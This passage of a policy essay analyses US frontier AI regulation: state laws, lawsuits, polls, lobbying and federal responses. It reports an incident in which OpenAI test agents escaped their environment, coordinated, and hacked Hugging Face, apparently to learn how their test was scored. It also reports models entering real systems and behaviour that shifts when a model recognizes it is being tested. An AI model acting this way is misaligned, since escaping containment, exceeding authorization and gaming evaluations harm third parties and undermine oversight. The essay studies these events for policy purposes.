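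These findings cast the most doubt on tests of how a model chooses to behave. They cast less doubt on tests of safeguards, because the tester is trying to force a harmful answer and can see whether it worked. Tests of ability fall in between. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but one that fails might not have tried.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Agents running on these models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. An independent investigation by METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed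 to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned that its agents were involved only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July.

Few of the laws in this field clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone:

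| Rules | Report required in July 2026? | Report required for the same event in 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Probably not, because nobody died or was injured | Probably not |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Not in force | Probably not, because it uses California's definition |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Not in force | Probably not, if officials read it like California's law |
| Colorado and Texas AI acts | No | No |
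| European Union | Disputed, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market | Disputed until the Commission or a court decides |
| Federal government | No specific duty for AI developers | No, unless Congress passes one |

It is uncertain whether California law required OpenAI to report the incident. SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers applies even if no one is hurt. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers evaluations designed to provoke deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. If the agents did deceive OpenAI to get out, the state could argue that a report was due, but it would also have to show that they were running on a frontier model as the law defines it. If OpenAI did file a report, it would be confidential.

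New York's original RAISE bill would have fitted this case much better because it defined incidents more broadly. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, would also cover a loss of control that hurt nobody.

The European exemption may also not cover every model involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June. The argument that the law does not yet apply is stronger for the other model KQED mentions, which OpenAI had not released.

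### What federal bodies could do

Several federal bodies could have responded, but none had a power designed for the situation. CAISI could have asked to examine the models under its voluntary agreement with OpenAI. The Commerce Department could have tried to restrict them with export controls, as it had with Anthropic's, though the legal basis would have been just as doubtful. The FTC could have sued if OpenAI had misled consumers about its safeguards.

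Criminal law is hard to apply here because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally gain access to a computer without permission. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant this to happen, and no evidence of that has emerged. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, people would probably call it cyber-espionage and a crime under the act.

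OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The SI Force's call for incident reports in October created no legal duty.

### Whether an audit or a test would have caught it

A government test of the models would probably have confirmed that they were very good at hacking, which OpenAI already knew. It might not have shown that the company's test environment was insecure, because testers usually examine the model, not the developer's network.

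A compliance audit might have done better. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had already escaped. An auditor could find such failures in records if the framework covered them, but an annual audit could easily have come months too late.

Public disclosure did lead to one useful discovery. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its test logs. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber policy at the company, told California legislators on 10 August that it had found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet and models had got into real organizations' systems. The models acted as if they were still in an exercise. The company halted the testing, told the organizations and asked an outside group to review the cases, according to the transcript in CalMatters'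 *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

Anthropic did not notice the three cases until it looked for them. This shows a weakness in any duty to report incidents, because the deadline starts only when a company discovers or suspects one. A developer that monitors its models badly will have less to report than a careful one.

Testing can also easily miss rare events. Three cases in 141,000 logs is about one in 47,000. If each log represents one test, an evaluator who ran 1,000 similar tests would have about a 2 percent chance of seeing even one case, and would need about 141,000 tests to raise that chance to 95 percent. The true rate depends on how often people set up a test incorrectly, so it could be much higher at another company.

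### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general acted publicly before any federal agency did. In early August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). In their letter, they faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

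Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco. The complaint's title page cites two older laws, not SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights.

The suit makes three main allegations:

- OpenAI told the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, and this was misleading.
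- It knew that the models could behave unpredictably and destructively, and tested them in a flawed environment anyway, so the attack was foreseeable.
- It obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay civil penalties, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and said the company had strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's three cases support his point that OpenAI is not alone, but this is not a defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people.

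The deception claim looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with its internal records. Nuisance law traditionally dealt with things like blocked roads and polluted water, but a California appeals court extended it in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), holding paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. OpenAI can answer that its agents have injured nobody, whereas lead paint had poisoned many children.

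The state could still invoke SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on a violation of another statute. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published framework, the state could argue that OpenAI also violated SB 53. That argument would be the first test in court of whether a company must keep the promises in its framework.

The investigation has already produced information that OpenAI's disclosures had not. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may be based on different definitions, but the gap is large enough to matter. Bonta says that even with subpoenas, the state received mostly public material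 and redacted messages.

Four non-profit organizations have also used the Unfair Competition Law, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Unlike the attorney general, they will have to show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property.

### What each instrument can detect

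The instruments look for different failures, and each could be tested with figures that nobody now publishes.

| Instrument | Can detect | Tends to miss | Figures that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and reports | Weakened promises, and releases that seem to contradict them | Anything the company leaves out or doesn't know | How often companies change a release or a safeguard after outside criticism |
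| Incident reports | Patterns across companies | Events that fall outside the definition or that nobody notices | Incidents per million hours of agent activity, including those without injuries |
| Compliance audits | Skipped tests, missing approvals and false statements | Dangerous models that meet a weak framework, and well-hidden breaches | How often a second auditor, chosen at random, disagrees with the first |
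| Government tests | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Rare behaviour, and behaviour that changes when the model recognizes a test | The share of deliberately planted faults that testers find, and the share of reported faults that developers fix |

Incident rates would be the most useful of these figures because they come closest to measuring safety. They would be misleading without a common definition of an incident and a minimum standard of monitoring, since the company that looked hardest for incidents would appear the most dangerous. Regulators could check for this by searching a random sample of every developer's logs the way Anthropic searched its own.

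Illinois could learn the most about audits at little cost. When the audit duty begins in 2028, the state could ask developers to let it assign a second auditor to a few randomly chosen companies. If the second auditors found many more deviations than the first, the legislature would have good reason to change who chooses and pays the auditors. With about a dozen companies, the result would only be suggestive, but it would be the first direct evidence on whether an audit of a frontier developer can be trusted.

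## Why the approaches diverge

The evidence on what makes models safer is too thin to have determined which rules American governments chose, so they must have had other reasons. Five explanations are plausible: their legal powers and expertise, party politics, pressure from AI companies, the harm that officials fear most, and a mixture of copying and reacting to events. Each sounds convincing when applied to a single government but explains the full group less well. Democrats have weakened safety bills, Republicans have written them, and officials under a deregulating president forced a company to withdraw two models.

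### What each government is able to do

State legislatures can impose duties on companies, but states have few people who could test a frontier model and little access to classified information. The federal executive has testers at CAISI and classified knowledge at the NSA, but no licensing statute. From these facts alone, one would expect states to require documents and the federal government to negotiate or improvise.

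The three state laws on frontier developers rely on documents, and Illinois left extra checks to private auditors. Axios described federal policy as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions with few published standards. Dougherty reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators in April 2026 that the federal government "has the resources, expertise and institutions" to lead on frontier safety, though she still welcomed matching state laws.

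Neither Biden nor Trump had a licensing statute, but Biden still issued a general rule for every company above a compute threshold, so the gap in the law didn't force Trump's officials to improvise. A shortage of testers also didn't stop California's legislature from passing SB 1047, which included a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Congress could create any of these powers but hasn't passed a law to do so.

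Federal expertise also depends heavily on individuals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doesn't oversee AI testing, yet Axios reports that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, brought him its concerns about safety there. Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, clashed over the response, and Cairncross's head of policy was planning to leave. The lack of a licensing law helps explain why the government used an export order, but not why these officials acted when they did.

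### Party leaders and party voters

Party politics seems to explain only part of the divergence. A Democratic president ordered companies to report their tests, and a Republican president revoked the order. Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois. But they also control more than a dozen other states that have no comparable law, and the governors who vetoed SB 1047 and cut back the RAISE Act were Democrats.

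Party differences explain the divergence least well in Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Democrats have 78 seats in the House and 40 in the Senate, so at least 32 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators must have voted for the bill.

Republicans have also sponsored such bills. Sarah Lightner's bill in Michigan resembled the one that New York's Democratic legislature had just passed (Bloomberg Government, *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock*, 2025). In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have protected whistleblowers and required frontier developers to publish safety plans, child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026).

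On 12 February 2026, the White House intervened against Fiefia's bill with a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, replied that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the Republican majority leader in Utah's House nevertheless had the bill set aside, and that it never received a final vote.

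The memo and the bill's failure are both on record, and it is reasonable to infer that the memo caused the failure, since the bill had a Republican sponsor in a Republican legislature. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) found a similar pattern in Florida, where Governor Ron DeSantis wanted limits on AI, while the House speaker, also a Republican, wanted to leave it to federal regulators. DeSantis later said that overriding state laws without a federal replacement would be an "amnesty for Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026).

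Others dissented too. In June 2025, 17 of the country's 27 Republican governors asked Congress to drop its proposed moratorium on state AI laws, as Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) reported. In their letter, published by the Arkansas Governor's Office, they endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but objected to taking away states' powers to protect their citizens. The governors were defending their power to regulate but didn't necessarily want to use it on frontier developers. None of those 17 states has since passed a law like SB 53.

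Some defenders of state power are less supportive of local power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315 prevents local governments from regulating AI themselves, which is roughly the restriction Trump wants Congress to place on states.

Voters in the two parties disagree less than these disputes suggest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. It found that 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The margin of error was 3.5 points for the full sample and larger for each party, so it is uncertain whether most Republicans held this view. But only 8 percent of all respondents thought the government had done too much.

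A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May found an even smaller partisan gap, with 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans saying regulation should put protecting the public before promoting innovation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a survey of 1,690 adults in June, found 89 percent support both for making companies disclose safety tests and for independent review before release. It found 80 percent support for letting the federal government block a risky system.

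Advocacy groups report similar figures, but their questions deserve more scrutiny. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) found that 81 percent of 750 Republican voters would let the federal government delay a dangerous system. In the scenario they were given, national security experts had already found a serious threat, which made it easy to say yes. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies, each presented with the strongest objection to it. They preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation.

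These polls don't show that many people will vote based on AI policy. In July, 51 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on it, so politicians are fairly free to take either side. The party divide is sharpest between Trump's White House and Democratic state governments, and Republican legislators seem to follow the party line mainly when the White House asks them to.

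### Campaign money

AI companies and investors have tried to influence the debate through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation under a single national rulebook. Its major donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

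Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on party primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went toward supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Stan gives slightly higher totals, with more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters want regulation.

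The networks were more cautious after that. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest such spending, $4.8 million from committees linked to Leading the Future, supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

This spending probably came too late to shape the main state laws. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 eleven months before Leading the Future existed and signed SB 53 a month after it started. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's backers as aiming to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push them. Bores's defeat did not deter Governor Pritzker from signing the Illinois law in July, or the Massachusetts Senate from voting for outside evaluations later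 that month. Fear of the money may have stopped other legislators from proposing bills, but that is conjecture.

### Lobbying and local industry

There is better evidence that companies influenced legislation through lobbying. California's legislative analysts attributed the removal of audits from SB 53 to opponents' concerns. Official documents rarely connect a change to its cause so directly.

The evidence from New York is more circumstantial. CCIA, a trade group that had asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, complained in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (October 2025) that the act banned risky releases "without any criteria for what an appropriate safeguard is". Two months later, Hochul made a similar criticism and the ban was removed, but she could have reached that conclusion on her own. CCIA also complained that both states had neglected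 dangers from smaller developers' models, and neither state fixed that.

The pattern across bills suggests that the largest developers matter more than their trade groups:

| Bill | Industry's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Strong opposition | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Anthropic in favour; trade groups opposed | Passed without audits |
| New York RAISE Act | CCIA asked for a veto | Signed, then cut back to match SB 53 |
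| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour; four trade groups opposed | Passed with audits |
| Massachusetts evaluations | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI and Google opposed | Undecided |

Companies could also be supporting bills they already expect to pass, because doing so earns them goodwill. Massachusetts will be a better test of whether company support helps bills pass, since the leading developers disagree there.

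It is also hard to say what the industry wants. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. By 2026, OpenAI was supporting the Illinois law while its president funded a campaign to override state laws.

A large local AI industry might make a state cautious about regulating AI, but the evidence is mixed. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and CCIA warned that strict rules would "propel innovation elsewhere". Illinois, which has no leading frontier developer, passed the strictest of the three laws. However, California was the first to act, and many states with no frontier developers have done nothing.

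A developer that moved away would still have to follow these laws if it kept its customers in the states that passed them. Dougherty reports that legislators estimate California, New York and Illinois have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market. A company can move its offices to Texas much more easily than it can give up those customers. The states could still lose jobs and tax revenue, which may explain why governors worry about the industry more than legislators do.

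### Four fears and four kinds of test

Officials who fear different harms need different tests, even for the same model:

| Main fear | What testers examine | When | A bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Whether a powerful model could help build a weapon or escape control | Before release and during internal use | It could contribute to mass harm |
| Discrimination | How a particular tool treats different groups | Once someone has chosen its use | One group does worse without good reason |
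| National security | Whether a model can break into important systems, judged with classified knowledge | Before adversaries can use it | It could defeat the country's defences |
| Competition with China | American and Chinese models side by side | Whenever a rival model appears | The American model is behind |

Someone worried mainly about catastrophe will accept a month's delay to finish testing, while someone worried mainly about China will count it as a loss. They can also favor different policies when tests show that a model is dangerous, since the first may want to keep it from the public and the second only from foreign rivals.

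Differences in what people fear explain why Colorado and California wrote such different laws, even though Democrats run both states and both are short of testers. But this explanation comes close to restating the facts unless there is separate evidence of what people fear and why. For example, saying that Colorado regulates discrimination because its legislators worry about discrimination adds little on its own.

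In June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI. That 20-point gap is much larger than the 6-point gap Fox found on protecting the public, though the questions aren't strictly comparable. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Party may therefore affect policy mostly by influencing whether people worry more about AI's dangers or about losing the lead.

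Texas fits this explanation poorly, because witnesses there warned about accidental bias but the legislature banned only intentional discrimination. Governments can also have several fears at once. Utah's HB 286 covered both catastrophic risk and child safety. Including child safety helped the bill's supporters politically, because Trump's December 2025 order had listed it among the subjects to leave to states. The Republican legislators who wrote to Trump pointed to that exception.

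### Shared drafters and a shared text

Three legislatures are unlikely to have arrived at the same definitions independently, and CSIS attributes the similarity to the people involved. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, shortly after the veto, began chairing a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote Newsom's expert report and was vice-chair of the code's group on transparency. State legislators coordinated with one another, and many of the same advocacy groups, some with the same philanthropic funders, worked on both the state bills and the European code.

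Lawmakers from both parties drew on the same advisers. The Secure AI Project worked on SB 53 and the Illinois law, both passed by Democratic legislatures, and one of its analysts testified for a Michigan bill sponsored by Lightner, a Republican, according to MIRS News.

The wording of other bills also suggests copying between the parties. Fiefia's bill in Utah required "public safety and child protection plans", and the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, the earlier bill from the Democrat Daniel Didech, required a "public safety and child protection plan". Either one legislator borrowed from the other or someone supplied the phrase to both.

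Legislators had a starting point in the safety frameworks that the leading developers already published. Anthropic also published a proposed transparency framework for legislators while the main state bills were under discussion. Legislators didn't simply adopt it. SB 53 requires companies to address the protection of model weights, which CSIS was surprised to find missing from Anthropic's proposal.

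CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect". Once Newsom had signed a text that companies could tolerate, New York and the sponsor of the Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it. This explanation fits the bills' definitions better than the duties they impose. Illinois kept its audits, and in July 2026, a month after the period CSIS studied, the Massachusetts Senate voted for outside evaluations, which go well beyond SB 53.

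### Whether Europe set the pattern

An alternative explanation is the "Brussels effect", Anu Bradford's term for the spread of European rules to other countries. Companies may follow a strict European rule everywhere because one standard is cheaper than several, and other governments may then copy it. The dates give this some support, since the EU published its final code in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, and the two texts have much in common.

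SB 53, though, lacks distinctively European features that it should have if California had copied Europe. It keeps Biden's compute threshold, doesn't cover large-scale manipulation, and leaves out Europe's power to designate smaller models. An early draft let the attorney general propose covering less wealthy developers, but only the legislature could have approved the change.

Some of the influence ran from the US to Europe. CSIS says Biden's order became a benchmark for the Europeans negotiating the AI Act's rules on frontier models. It also reports that SB 1047's shutdown requirement and duties on cloud companies went further than anything European legislators had seriously considered. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the CSIS piece, now advises a political group in the European Parliament, so she has no obvious reason to play down Europe's role.

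It is more plausible that signing the European code gave companies one less reason to fight SB 53, since the code already required them to have a safety framework. But most of the leading developers had promised at Seoul the year before to publish frameworks, so even this effect was probably small.

### Why one model moved the White House

On 12 February 2026 the White House opposed a Utah bill that would have made developers publish safety plans. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models. Trump's party and legal powers stayed the same between those dates, and the biggest change was the arrival of Mythos Preview.

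Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said officials were considering a process under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. A few months earlier, a supporter of SB 1047 could have said the same. The June order was milder, but its scope reflected the event that prompted it, since its tests cover only hacking, the ability that made Mythos alarming.

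The threat of hacking also got the attention of officials who had not worked much on AI. According to Axios, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive to Bessent's concern about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Security weaknesses at banks were a more immediate problem for the Treasury than the chance that a future model might escape control.

The White House staff was also changing. David Sacks, one of the main architects of the hands-off policy, had stepped back from daily work there, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Mythos might have had less effect a year earlier, when both had more say.

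Events have shaped state law less. Didech alluded to Mythos when Pritzker signed the Illinois act, and Mythos may have won the bill some votes. But the bill's text was largely based on SB 53, which California had passed the year before.

### Ranking the explanations

The table covers eleven cases, counting Trump's two phases separately. An explanation fits a case if someone who knew only the fact behind the explanation could have guessed roughly what the government did.

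| Explanation | Cases it fits | Cases that resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear (7) | Biden, Trump in 2025, Trump in June 2026, California, New York, Illinois, Colorado | Texas, Utah, Michigan, Congress |
| Party (6) | Biden, Trump in 2025, California, New York, Texas, Utah | Trump in June 2026, Illinois, Colorado, Michigan, Congress |
| Copying and events (5) | Biden, Trump in June 2026, California, New York, Illinois | Trump in 2025, Colorado, Texas, Utah, Michigan, Congress |
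| Powers and capacity (4) | Trump in June 2026, California, New York, Illinois | Biden, Trump in 2025, Colorado, Texas, Utah, Michigan, Congress |
| Industry influence (4) | Trump in 2025, California, New York, Illinois | Biden, Trump in June 2026, Colorado, Texas, Utah, Michigan, Congress |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Biden's order counts as a response to events because it came in the year after ChatGPT's release, when many governments were newly worried about AI. Colorado counts as evidence against the party explanation because Democrats passed the country's broadest AI law and then repealed most of its duties. If Colorado were counted in favour instead, the party and fear explanations would be tied.

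Fear comes first partly because it explains the least about causes. Party better predicts whether a government wants binding rules at all, though it fails most clearly in Illinois. Copying best explains the wording of the state laws. Government powers and industry influence come last, but they explain details that the others don't, such as why Commerce used an export order and why SB 53 lost its audits.

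None of the five explanations fits Michigan or Congress. Lightner's bill had not passed by June 2026, even though it had a sponsor from the party that controlled the House, support from both parties and a model in New York. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the presidency in 2025, yet the Senate overwhelmingly rejected Trump's preferred freeze on state laws. In September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

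These two cases may not need a special explanation, because most bills fail whatever their subject. Crowded calendars, approaching elections and disagreements over details are usually enough to stop a bill.
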